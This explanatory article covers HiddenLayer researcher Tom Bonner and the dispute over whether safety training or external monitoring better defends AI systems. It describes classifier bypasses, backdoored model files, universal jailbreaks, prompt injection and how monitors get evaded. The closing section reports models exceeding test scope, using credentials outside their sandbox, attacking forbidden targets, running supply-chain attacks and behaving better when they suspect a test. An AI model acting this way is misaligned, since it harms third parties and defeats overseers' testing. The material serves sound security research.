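# Tom Bonner and HiddenLayer on the limits of safety training and the case for external AI security

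## Who Tom Bonner is and what the dispute is about

Tom Bonner is a computer security researcher who has led research at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security for artificial intelligence systems. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse harmful requests. HiddenLayer argues that outsiders can get round these refusals at scale, and that any organisation using a model therefore needs monitoring and attack testing that do not depend on the model's maker. Both sides agree that refusals sometimes fail. They disagree about how far better training can fix this, and about whether safeguards placed around a model withstand a determined attacker any better than the model does.

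Bonner is connected to this dispute more through his job than through his public statements, which mostly concern a different weakness, malicious code hidden in model files.

### Career

Bonner spent most of his working life on conventional malware. His speaker's biography for OWASP's *Malice in Chains* (2024), a talk at a software security conference in Lisbon, credits him with over two decades in the field. *Tom Bonner*, his entry in the business directory The Org, lists his posts: malware detection and analysis at Norman Shark, head of technology and threat research at Promon, security consultant at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Director of Threat Research at Cylance and Distinguished Threat Researcher at BlackBerry.

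Bonner was Senior Director of Adversarial ML Research at HiddenLayer in 2022, according to a company announcement in SourceSecurity's *HiddenLayer* news collection. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make systems that learn from data fail. By June 2024 he was Vice President of Research.

His current position is less certain. In January 2026 HiddenLayer's company page still listed him as Vice President. The Org's May 2026 entry is headed "SVP Of Research", but its text calls him VP. By November 2026 HiddenLayer's web page *Advancing the Science of AI Security* introduced ten members of the company's research team. Bonner was not among them, though this is weak evidence that he has left.

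### The 2019 bypass at Cylance

HiddenLayer traces its origin to the summer of 2019 and to Cylance, an antivirus firm that BlackBerry had recently bought. Cylance's product used a neural network to detect malicious programs. On 18 July, an Australian security firm, Skylight Cyber, published a report showing that small additions to a malicious file could make the product classify it as harmless. In Skylight's test, the product missed almost 90 percent of 384 altered malware programs, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*.

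Skylight called this a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but rejected the label, saying the technique got past one component of the product "in certain circumstances". It issued fixes within days. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that most researchers would have warned Cylance before going public, but Skylight had not. The most useful account is *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), from the CERT Coordination Center, which had no stake in the dispute. In it, two analysts put the reported success rate at about 85 percent and Cylance's internal figure at 50 percent. They thought the difference hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort either way.

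HiddenLayer's company page describes the episode in stronger terms, as a "real-world" attack in which attackers gained the means to "infect every Cylance customer". However, researchers found the flaw and published it, and the CERT analysts named no victims. The episode was a serious demonstration, but the public accounts do not show a criminal campaign.

The founders' part in it is better documented. Chris Sestito, who led threat research at Cylance, worked on the response with Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns, and the three later founded HiddenLayer. ReversingLabs (2025) interviewed Malcolm Harkins, who was Cylance's chief security and trust officer until shortly before the bypass and now holds the same title at HiddenLayer. Harkins recalled that the founders spent months on the repair and came away thinking that AI models could be protected the way companies already protected laptops and servers,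 with software that watches for signs of intrusion and reacts to them.

No source shows that Bonner took part in that response. He worked for both Cylance and BlackBerry, and in a 2022 post presenting its detection-and-response product, HiddenLayer recalled how "our team scrambled to assess the impact". But that phrase doesn't establish who was involved, and the accounts that give names mention only the three founders.

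HiddenLayer (2024) wrote to the US standards agency NIST, over Harkins's signature, listing the security certifications that Cylance held at the time and stating that none of Cylance's controls had mitigated the attack. Harkins argued that they could not have, because nobody had designed them with models in mind. The CERT analysts treated the flaw as one instance of a general weakness in machine learning and expected no easy solution. They judged that even after the patch, an attacker would almost certainly have enough left to exploit. They advised Cylance's customers to add other layers of detection, and makers of security products to keep using older methods such as fixed rules and signatures of known malware.

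Their advice fits HiddenLayer's case only partly. Cylance's product was itself a safeguard, a learned model that screened other software, and it failed. That failure is a good argument for having more than one layer, but it gives little reason to expect another layer of machine learning to be hard to evade. HiddenLayer's 2022 announcement described its own flagship product as using a "patent-pending ML-based approach".

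### Bonner's early research: models as software

Bonner's best-documented work began with the way people share models. Training a model is expensive, so organisations download pre-trained ones from public repositories such as Hugging Face. In December 2022 HiddenLayer demonstrated that such a download could carry ransomware. Bonner explained the work two months later in CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (2023), a podcast interview he gave with his colleague Eoin Wickens.

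A common file format for models can contain program code as well as data. Bonner's team hid a malicious program in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, changing them so slightly that the model worked as before. The hidden program ran as soon as someone loaded the file. Bonner said the format's documentation had warned against untrusted files for about ten years, and his team wanted to take the problem "to its logical extreme".

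Bonner worried that most security software did not inspect models closely, and that suppliers had almost no means of signing a model so that a customer could tell whether somebody had altered it. A reputable vendor could pass on a tampered model without knowing. He estimated that the skill required for an attack was "quite low", and his team was just starting to find real attacks that used the same file format. He advised people not to load models from the internet onto company machines, to scan the ones they did use, and to watch how a model behaved in an isolated environment first.

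In their 2024 Lisbon talk, Bonner and Marta Janus turned this into a principle. According to the abstract, attackers can exploit models "in the same way as any other software", and users should treat them with the same caution. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024), released that October, announced a kind of backdoor that needs no malicious code. The attacker alters the sequence of operations that turns a model's input into its output, so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen result, and the change survives later training by the customer. As an example of this type of backdoor, Harkins described to ReversingLabs an image classifier that reliably recognises a German Shepherd but labels it a Pomeranian when triggered. Bonner said in the release that the method "bypasses traditional security controls".

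All of these attacks require somebody to tamper with the model before the victim uses it. An attack that gets round a refusal arrives as ordinary text and leaves the model file intact, so a scanner has nothing to find. Bonner's early research is therefore not direct evidence about refusals, but like HiddenLayer's later argument, it treats a model as a component that somebody else should check.

### The terms, in one example

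Suppose an online shoe shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and returns. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the shop, which built the model into its site, is the deployer.

In safety training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. For example, the chatbot refuses when an angry customer whose parcel has gone missing asks it to write a threatening letter to the courier. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This produces a tendency spread across billions of numbers rather than a written rule that the software looks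 up, so a request in an unusual form can fall outside what the training covered.

If the customer finds a wording that gets the letter written anyway, that wording is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single wording that can be reused for many kinds of harmful request, and it is transferable if it also works on many models. The shop can tolerate one customer getting one rude letter after an afternoon of trying, but a universal jailbreak is a bigger problem because people with no skill can share and use it.

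Prompt injection is a different problem. A prankster might leave a product review containing an instruction to recommend only red shoes. When another customer asks about hiking boots, the chatbot reads the reviews to prepare its answer and recommends red shoes. Nobody has asked for anything that safety training covers, but the chatbot has followed instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, accordingly defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built with language models. HiddenLayer uses the term more loosely. In *Universal Bypass Discovery*, the company's summary of its universal jailbreak, Kristin Sestito (2025) calls the jailbreak a "prompt injection technique".

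The shop can also add external controls, meaning any safeguard outside the model's own weights. A guardrail screens incoming messages or outgoing answers, often using another model. Detection and response means watching the traffic, where forty versions of the same letter request in ten minutes might trigger an alert or a block. Permission limits can let the chatbot look up an order but not issue a refund. Before opening the service, the shop can also hire people to attack it and report what they find, which is called red teaming.

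These controls can fail in different ways. A guardrail has to recognise an attack, so an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and adjusts the attack to it, can keep rewording the request until the guardrail passes it too. The limit on refunds doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls what the chatbot writes, though it does nothing about the letter.

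### Who said what

The claim that safety training fails at scale comes from Bonner's colleagues at HiddenLayer. Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz wrote the April 2025 research post that announced the universal jailbreak. Chris Sestito, now the chief executive, has given most of the press quotes about it and has argued on a podcast that guardrails should not come from the company that builds the model. Harkins makes HiddenLayer's case to regulators.

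RLHF entered the dispute through a 2025 Forbes article, *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards*, which HiddenLayer reposted on its site. The article described RLHF as the supposed backbone of model alignment and suggested that confidence in it "may be dangerously misplaced". Bonner is not known to have mentioned RLHF by name in public, and neither his 2023 interview nor the abstract of his Lisbon talk discusses refusals or jailbreaks.

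Bonner came closest to the wider argument in an early announcement of HiddenLayer's research team, preserved in Content Engine's *HiddenLayer Creates a Threat Intelligence Team Focused on Thwarting ML Attacks*. He promised help with countermeasures "through the monitoring of deployed models" and with ways for defenders to respond to attacks. This is a commitment to external controls and should not be quoted as a verdict on safety training.

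### HiddenLayer's commercial interest

HiddenLayer makes its money by selling the kind of security it recommends. It sells a scanner for model files, automated red teaming, and runtime protection, its name for detection and response. On 2 September 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round, double the $50 million it raised in September 2023. Delta-v Capital led the new round, and the other investors included Morgan Stanley and Microsoft's venture fund M12. The company also reported in the release that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold over the past year and that it had signed more than 50 new customers. It gave no revenue figure in dollars, so the growth may have started from a small base. Arghire (2026) reported in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that the money would go towards protecting AI coding agents, which write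 software with little supervision.

The interest extends to public policy. In his letter to NIST, Harkins asked the agency to write requirements for "purpose built" runtime protection into its standards. A few pages earlier he had described HiddenLayer's own product of that type.

The company may still be right, but this matters more for some of its claims than for others. Anyone with access to a model can test whether a jailbreak works on it, regardless of who published the jailbreak or why. HiddenLayer's claims about its products are harder to check. Its research page advertises a reduction of more than 75 percent in "exposure to AI exploits" without explaining how this was measured.

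The commercial interests of AI developers and security vendors also overlap. In its release, HiddenLayer mentions work for an unnamed "leading frontier model provider" with more than 700 million weekly users. The 2025 jailbreak worked on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Both companies are founding members, with HiddenLayer, of an alliance that the software company ServiceNow set up to help businesses govern their AI.

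## HiddenLayer's case for security outside the model

### The 2022 proposal

HiddenLayer first made its case in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. It focused mostly on classifiers, such as models that sort files into safe and malicious, or card payments into honest and fraudulent. The usual defence for such a model was robustness, which means building or training the model so that small, deliberate changes to an input no longer fool it. Avendano (2022), in *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, objected that robustness makes models more complex, which reduces accuracy, slows performance and raises retraining costs, but gave no figures for these effects.

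Retraining a model after an attack looked no better, because it is expensive, the owner may not notice the attack for weeks or months, and the next attack would require retraining again. Avendano instead proposed "security through visibility", which means watching what people send to the model and stepping in when the traffic looks wrong.

Bonner's part in this post is unclear. On the day it came out, Security Informed (2022) ran a press text naming him as the person who explains, in the team's blog, how companies can protect their AI with the new product. The post now carries Avendano's byline. Bonner may have written some of it, or the company may have used him only as its spokesman. He was publicly linked to the argument, but the post's wording can't be reliably attributed to him.

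Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent card payments. The bank's software turns each payment into a vector, a list of numbers that represent things like the amount and the time, and the model returns a prediction. HiddenLayer's client, a small program that sits around the model, copies the vector and the prediction and sends both to a separate cloud service. That service looks for anomalies using rules of thumb and machine learning. When it finds one, it alerts the bank's security staff and labels the type of attack. The staff can limit how often the suspect user may query the model, block that user, redirect the traffic while they study it, or ask a colleague to review the case. They can also return altered predictions to mislead the attacker.

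HiddenLayer tried four well-known attacks with free tools. It got malware past a detector, fooled a face classifier, evaded a fraud check and made a working copy of a model by querying it. The product issued "a flurry of alerts" during the malware attack. For the others, Avendano described patterns that could reveal the attacker, such as a large batch of almost identical images. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

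False alarms matter a lot here because attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's model handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are part of an attack. A detector that catches 95 percent of the attack payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would produce 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to an attack. HiddenLayer's product may have done far better than this, but a demonstration can't establish that.

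The "visibility" is also one-way. Avendano called security through obscurity a losing battle, but he also cited attackers' inability to study how the cloud service detects them as one of its advantages.

### The move to language models

By 2025 HiddenLayer was applying the same reasoning to language models, with trained refusals in place of robustness. That April, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) listed 21 models from eight providers as affected by a universal jailbreak, three of them only after adjustments. It recorded a yes for each model but gave no success rate or number of attempts.

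They concluded from this that relying solely on RLHF to control a model is inherently flawed. They also concluded that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content", so users need additional security tools, and they gave their own company's platform as an example. SecurityWeek repeated the claim about self-monitoring as fact, but it is stronger than the evidence. A successful jailbreak shows only that a model failed to block dangerous content on that occasion, and McCauley and colleagues found the more advanced reasoning models slightly harder to jailbreak.

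Their colleague Kristin Sestito explained why HiddenLayer did not expect developers to fix the problem. Developers could retrain the model to suppress the jailbreak, but she compared this to "whack-a-mole", since blocking one trick tends to leave room for another and can make the model worse at legitimate tasks. They could also remove the material behind the weakness from the training data, but she considered this infeasible. The Forbes article therefore described a second layer of defence, a separate monitor that needs no change to the model.

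Pearcy (2025) made the most careful version of this case that August, in *LLM Security 101*. Pearcy granted that safety training significantly reduces harmful output and gives "meaningful defense" against people who reuse old attacks, but argued that it fails against skilled attackers who devise new ones or adapt.

### The argument in full

Put together and stated as strongly as the evidence allows, HiddenLayer's argument is this:

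1. Attackers can get round trained refusals, and no developer has shown that its training will hold against all of them.
2. One bypass can serve many attackers and many models.
3. Retraining after each attack is slow and costly, and may remove one trick while leaving the underlying weakness.
4. A model cannot reliably police itself, because the text that corrupts its answer can also corrupt its decision about whether to answer.
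5. Deployers therefore need detection that works independently of the model, and regular red teaming to find out what still gets through.

Pearcy's point about self-policing is the most interesting of these. In a model with safety training, the same network writes the answer and decides whether to refuse. A separate monitor might still recognise an attack that has persuaded the model to comply. But a model's judgement can improve. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on. This result is compatible with the claim that a model "cannot reliably police itself", but not with the claim that it is "incapable" of doing so.

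A developer that hosts its own model can change the filters around it without retraining, which weakens the claim that repairs are slow. Pearcy is right that retraining itself takes time, since the developer must also check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that gave help with cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government issued its order on 12 June and had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, with the jailbreak addressed. That took only weeks, but few developers will ever have a stronger incentive to hurry, so it is closer to the best case than to the normal one.

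Pearcy also gave a reason for outside controls that would hold even if jailbreaks were rare. Developers train their models against harms that worry everyone, such as help with weapons. The shoe shop from the earlier example has its own worries, such as a customer persuading its chatbot to promise an enormous discount, which is probably a more common and likely problem for a shop than a request about anthrax. No developer will train a model on one shop's pricing policy. If the shop fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the shop's own material, it may also weaken the refusals the developer put in.

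### What HiddenLayer asks deployers to do

In *Learn from our AI Security Experts*, a collection of posts with advice for 2026, HiddenLayer recommends that deployers check a model for tampering before release and use red teaming to learn how it behaves under attack. After release, they should keep testing the model and monitor it in use.

The monitoring now covers much more than it did in 2022. Many language models can make tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as look up an order or delete a file. In August 2026 HiddenLayer announced a product for AI coding agents that tracks an agent's work from the first prompt through the files it opens and the commands it runs. The product can remove passwords before they reach the model and block commands that look unsafe.

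Monitoring tool calls is an improvement on monitoring text. A monitor that detects the shop's chatbot attempting a $900 refund on a $60 pair of shoes can stop it without examining the message that caused it. Checking prompts and documents for malicious instructions gives customers less privacy, because the monitor has to read them. In 2022, by contrast, HiddenLayer could promise customers that it received only numbers and could not reconstruct the original data.

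The company also wants these controls to be independent of any single model provider, partly because a business that uses models from four developers would rather have one set of checks than four. Some government networks also have no internet connection, so a control that has to contact its vendor's cloud is useless there. This independence is limited, however, because HiddenLayer's product for coding agents connects through the access points each agent's maker provides. The company acknowledges that how firmly the product can intervene depends on the platform.

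None of this advice requires buying a detection product. A shop can also move security outside the model by removing its chatbot's ability to issue refunds.

### Whether the lesson from malware carries over

Part of the lesson that HiddenLayer's founders learned from the 2019 antivirus bypass applies to language models. Malware classifiers and chatbots are both learned systems whose mistakes nobody can list in advance, and a mistake that one person discovers can be useful to everyone else.

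The 2022 detection method carries over less well to jailbreaks. The attacks in those demonstrations depended on sending a model many queries and learning from the results, which made them detectable because an honest customer does not submit thousands of nearly identical payments. Someone with a finished jailbreak may need to send only one message. The search that produced it could have taken place months earlier, on another company's service or on a downloaded model, outside the reach of the deployer's monitor. This becomes more likely the more transferable a jailbreak is, so the transferability that makes universal jailbreaks alarming also removes much of the early warning that HiddenLayer originally proposed.

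Some attackers have to keep trying, though, and the older idea still makes sense against them. In the comparison by Cisco, which also sells AI security, single-message attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 2 percent of the time and attacks over several messages about 11 percent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 3 and 25 percent. An attacker who needs several attempts leaves evidence in the earlier messages, which a monitor can use if it keeps them.

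Deciding what counts as an attack is also difficult. A program that steals passwords is malicious whoever sends it, but a nurse, a novelist and someone in danger might all ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words. A monitor for a language model therefore has to assess meaning and context, which makes false alarms harder to avoid than in the bank example.

HiddenLayer has adapted its detectors to read prompts, and McCauley and colleagues included a picture of the company's platform detecting their jailbreak. But they had invented the jailbreak, so this was about the easiest possible test of the platform.

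### Whether the old jailbreak still works

HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, has made a stronger claim than his researchers did. In its summary of a podcast interview he gave in 2026, HiddenLayer stated that a jailbreak it "published two years ago still works on every major model". The summary includes no test results and does not identify the jailbreak. It is probably the April 2025 one, although that was not yet two years old. The claim is also hard to reconcile with another HiddenLayer post from 2026, which said that jailbreaks "degrade as model providers patch them".

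The best independent evidence comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of flagship models from four developers. The researchers combined known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

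| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit. The true cost could be much higher, or there may have been nothing for this method to find.

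Timm and colleagues did not test HiddenLayer's jailbreak directly. They mostly adapted published techniques and did not replay the original prompts, because they expected those to do worse once developers had patched widely circulated attacks. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended systems. Their automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so their counts are probably somewhat low.

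Even so, the results make Sestito's claim about "every major model" hard to believe if he meant that the jailbreak reliably gets help with weapons or cyberattacks. He could be right if he meant only that it can still get some forbidden answer out of each model, perhaps on a milder subject. HiddenLayer could settle this by publishing which models it tested, what it asked them and how often the jailbreak worked.

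### From "can be bypassed" to "should not be relied on"

Safety training could still be worth relying on even if Sestito is right that the jailbreak works everywhere. People lock their front doors even though a competent burglar can open most of them, because the lock stops casual thieves and slows down the others. Whether a defence is worth relying on depends on how much effort it takes to beat and how bad the result would be.

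Jailbreaking now takes more effort, at least for some models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. His team jailbroke the older one in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. He called this real progress, but said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. For deployers, this means the added effort will deter casual attackers but not governments.

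HiddenLayer's writers differ in how much they infer from such failures. McCauley and colleagues objected to relying "solely" on RLHF, and Pearcy called built-in safety training an important first line of defence but wrote that no single defence can stop every jailbreak. The evidence supports these modest positions. The Forbes article suggested that the age of "secure-by-alignment AI" may be over, which doesn't follow from the failures. If one successful bypass were reason enough to reject a defence, most external controls would have to be rejected too.

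The FAR.AI results lend support to security outside the model. Timm and colleagues tested complete hosted services, whose developers usually place further defences around the trained model, so Claude's and GPT's good results cannot be credited to training alone. Timm and colleagues recommend more of these defences, including separate checks on a model's inputs and outputs.

But the defences in that test belonged to the developers, so HiddenLayer's case for security outside the model is better supported than its case for security outside the developer's control. A developer can also monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity, which a customer renting the model usually cannot see in full. The customer, however, knows things the developer doesn't, such as what a normal refund looks like and which employee should be reading which file. A shoe shop whose chatbot can't give away money can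 probably rely on its developer's safeguards, but a hospital whose AI agent can open patient records has much more reason to want its own monitor and to ask the vendor for the detection and false-alarm rates that were missing in 2022.

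## Whether safety training can be made harder to break

Many researchers who study safety training agree with HiddenLayer that it breaks easily. Prateek Mittal, an engineering professor at Princeton, calls chatbots' safety mechanisms "very fragile". But he and others regard this as a defect in how developers train models now, and they think better training can reduce it.

None of them appears to have answered Bonner or HiddenLayer by name. The Princeton paper that Mittal helped lead came out in June 2024, ten months before HiddenLayer announced its universal jailbreak, so it addresses only the general claim.

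### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. During safety training, the model learns to open its answer to a harmful request with something like an apology. An answer that opens this way almost always goes on to refuse, so training can produce refusals without changing much after the opening. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called the result shallow safety alignment and traced several known attacks to it.

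They also used it to explain how a customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its refusals, the risk Pearcy raised for HiddenLayer. If a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the response, a little extra training can remove it. One of their remedies is a fine-tuning method that limits how much those tokens can change.

Their main remedy is to train the model on answers that start badly and then recover. The shoe shop's chatbot might write the first line of the threatening letter, break off, and offer to draft a polite complaint instead. O'Regan (2025) reported in Princeton's account of the work, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that the method held up against a number of attacks. Mittal considered it necessary but not sufficient, and his colleague Peter Henderson warned that tighter constraints would make the model somewhat less useful. The experiments used Gemma and Llama-2,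 which are now old, and newer models may not have the weakness to the same degree.

Later work suggests that safety training can reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model in stages, and measures how strongly the model suppresses each successive token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. But the 200 test answers resembled the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the method performs on unfamiliar requests.

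*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's internal activity distinguishes a harmful answer from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful answer gets longer. The signal is weak at the words of the answer, but becomes clear when software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. This counts against McCauley and colleagues' claim that language models are "incapable" of monitoring themselves, because at least some models carry the information needed to recognise a harmful answer while they are writing it.

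### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

Ordinary refusal training shows a model many examples and leaves it to infer the rules. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the rules directly. OpenAI first gave a model the relevant policy and had it reason through requests. It then trained the model on that reasoning with the policy removed, so that the model had to recall the rules. Finally, a second model with access to the policy scored new answers, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

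The hope is that such a model will cope better with requests in an unusual form, because it works out the purpose of a request before answering. It should also make fewer needless refusals. If asked for a letter to the courier, the shop's chatbot could conclude that its rules forbid a threat but allow a stern complaint, and write the complaint.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists deliberative alignment among the changes that preceded stronger defences at several companies. The others include monitoring around the model and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. AISI tested the complete systems, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

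OpenAI has since switched off the safeguards that normally surround one of its models and tested it with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, publishing the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra refused 97.3 percent of the prompts seeking high-risk help with biology, 98.3 percent of those about severe violence and 91.5 percent of those about cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8, 48.3 and 59.0 percent.

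This comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had the prompts designed to beat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, Astra refused about 95 percent of the unfamiliar biology attacks and 83 percent of the unfamiliar cyber ones. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several messages. If retraining were only "whack-a-mole", as Kristin Sestito put it for HiddenLayer, gains on unfamiliar attacks should have been much smaller.

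It is less clear that reasoning about rules produced the jailbreak results. Astra was trained on many examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply in practice, but OpenAI attributes the results to robustness training, in which the model is trained against automated attackers. The two methods may well help each other, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

Kristin Sestito's other objection, that such training can make a model worse at legitimate work, has some support. Astra refused 2.2 percent of harmless biology questions, up from 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent, but let through only 95.3 percent of harmless ones, down from 99 percent. The extra refusals seem to be concentrated in sensitive fields such as biology, since OpenAI found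 Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests in general.

### The rising cost of a jailbreak

OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate jailbreaks. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

AISI measures that effort in expert working time. It doesn't name most of the models, but the published figures still give a rough picture. The first two rows below come from its trends report, and the next two from the talk *State of Jailbreaks* by Xander Davies of AISI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the figure for GPT-5.5. The last row comes from a summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 by the security vendor Penligent.

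| Model | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model A | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model B, released six months after A | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Unnamed model C | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Unnamed model C | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

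Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the rows don't form a trend, because they cover different subjects and AISI's methods improve from one test to the next. The most useful comparison is between the two figures for model C, since the model is the same in both. Its developer had put great effort into blocking help with biological weapons and much less into everything else.

Effort also explains more of a model's resistance to attack than intelligence does. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A deployer therefore can't assume that a smarter model will be harder to jailbreak.

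The GPT-5.6 row may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack on FAR.AI's leaderboard. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, and OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported. But a skilled human might still get through by adapting to the model's replies, which FAR.AI's attacks did not do.

Seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400 at $200 an hour, which is not much of an obstacle in itself, because one person could pay it once and share the result with thousands. The cost matters more when a developer hosts the model, notices the jailbreak spreading and blocks it, because the attackers then have to pay for a new one. Nobody can block a jailbreak this way on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that users can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and turn off any monitor attached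 to it.

An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, as FAR.AI pointed out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Finding a universal jailbreak that made Grok 4.5 help with cyberattacks cost an estimated $24. Better training at OpenAI or Anthropic does little to stop a criminal who can get similar help from a weaker system.

AISI responds that even a temporary delay in misuse is valuable. The most dangerous abilities appear first in a handful of leading models, and making those models hard to misuse gives governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. This is a good reason for developers to keep improving safety training, but it is less reassuring for deployers such as hospitals, because an attacker targeting a hospital only needs to succeed against the model it uses.

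### Behaviour when nobody is attacking

Researchers who work on alignment want a model to resist attackers, but also to stay within its instructions and leave other people's systems alone when nobody is trying to trick it. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who founded the AI security company Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, describes three dangers in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*: outsiders manipulating someone else's AI system, users misusing their own, and the system doing harm by itself. He expects them to become pressing in that order but to cause very different amounts of harm, so he wants work on all three to start now.

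Harm of the last kind has already occurred on a small scale. In a 2026 test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic normally places around its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had jailbroken the model. The prompt was a routine instruction from a legitimate tester, so a filter for hostile prompts would have had nothing to detect.

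Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did much better in Anthropic's own tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

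Results can also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. Before Astra's public release, AISI ran its own simulated cyber tests, in which the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into software that other people rely on. It carried out such attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests therefore ranked the models in opposite orders, and a deployer who had read only OpenAI's results would have misjudged the risk.

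Tests of everyday office work matter more to most deployers. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous tasks in realistic email, browsing and sales software, where a careless step could leak data or spend money without permission. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome of this sort in 18.8 percent of tests, and the newer one, Astra, did so in 3.4 percent. Written instructions about when to ask the user for approval reduced Astra's rate to 3.0 percent and Sol's to 8.0 percent, which was still higher than Astra's rate without the instructions.

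Chris Sestito, HiddenLayer's chief executive, considers bad actors and careless deployment a larger danger than models that misbehave on their own. The Mythos 5 incident partly supports him. The model could reach real organisations only because the testers had connected it to the internet, which AISI no longer does by default in its cyber tests. Careful deployment would have prevented the damage but would not have changed what the model attempted.

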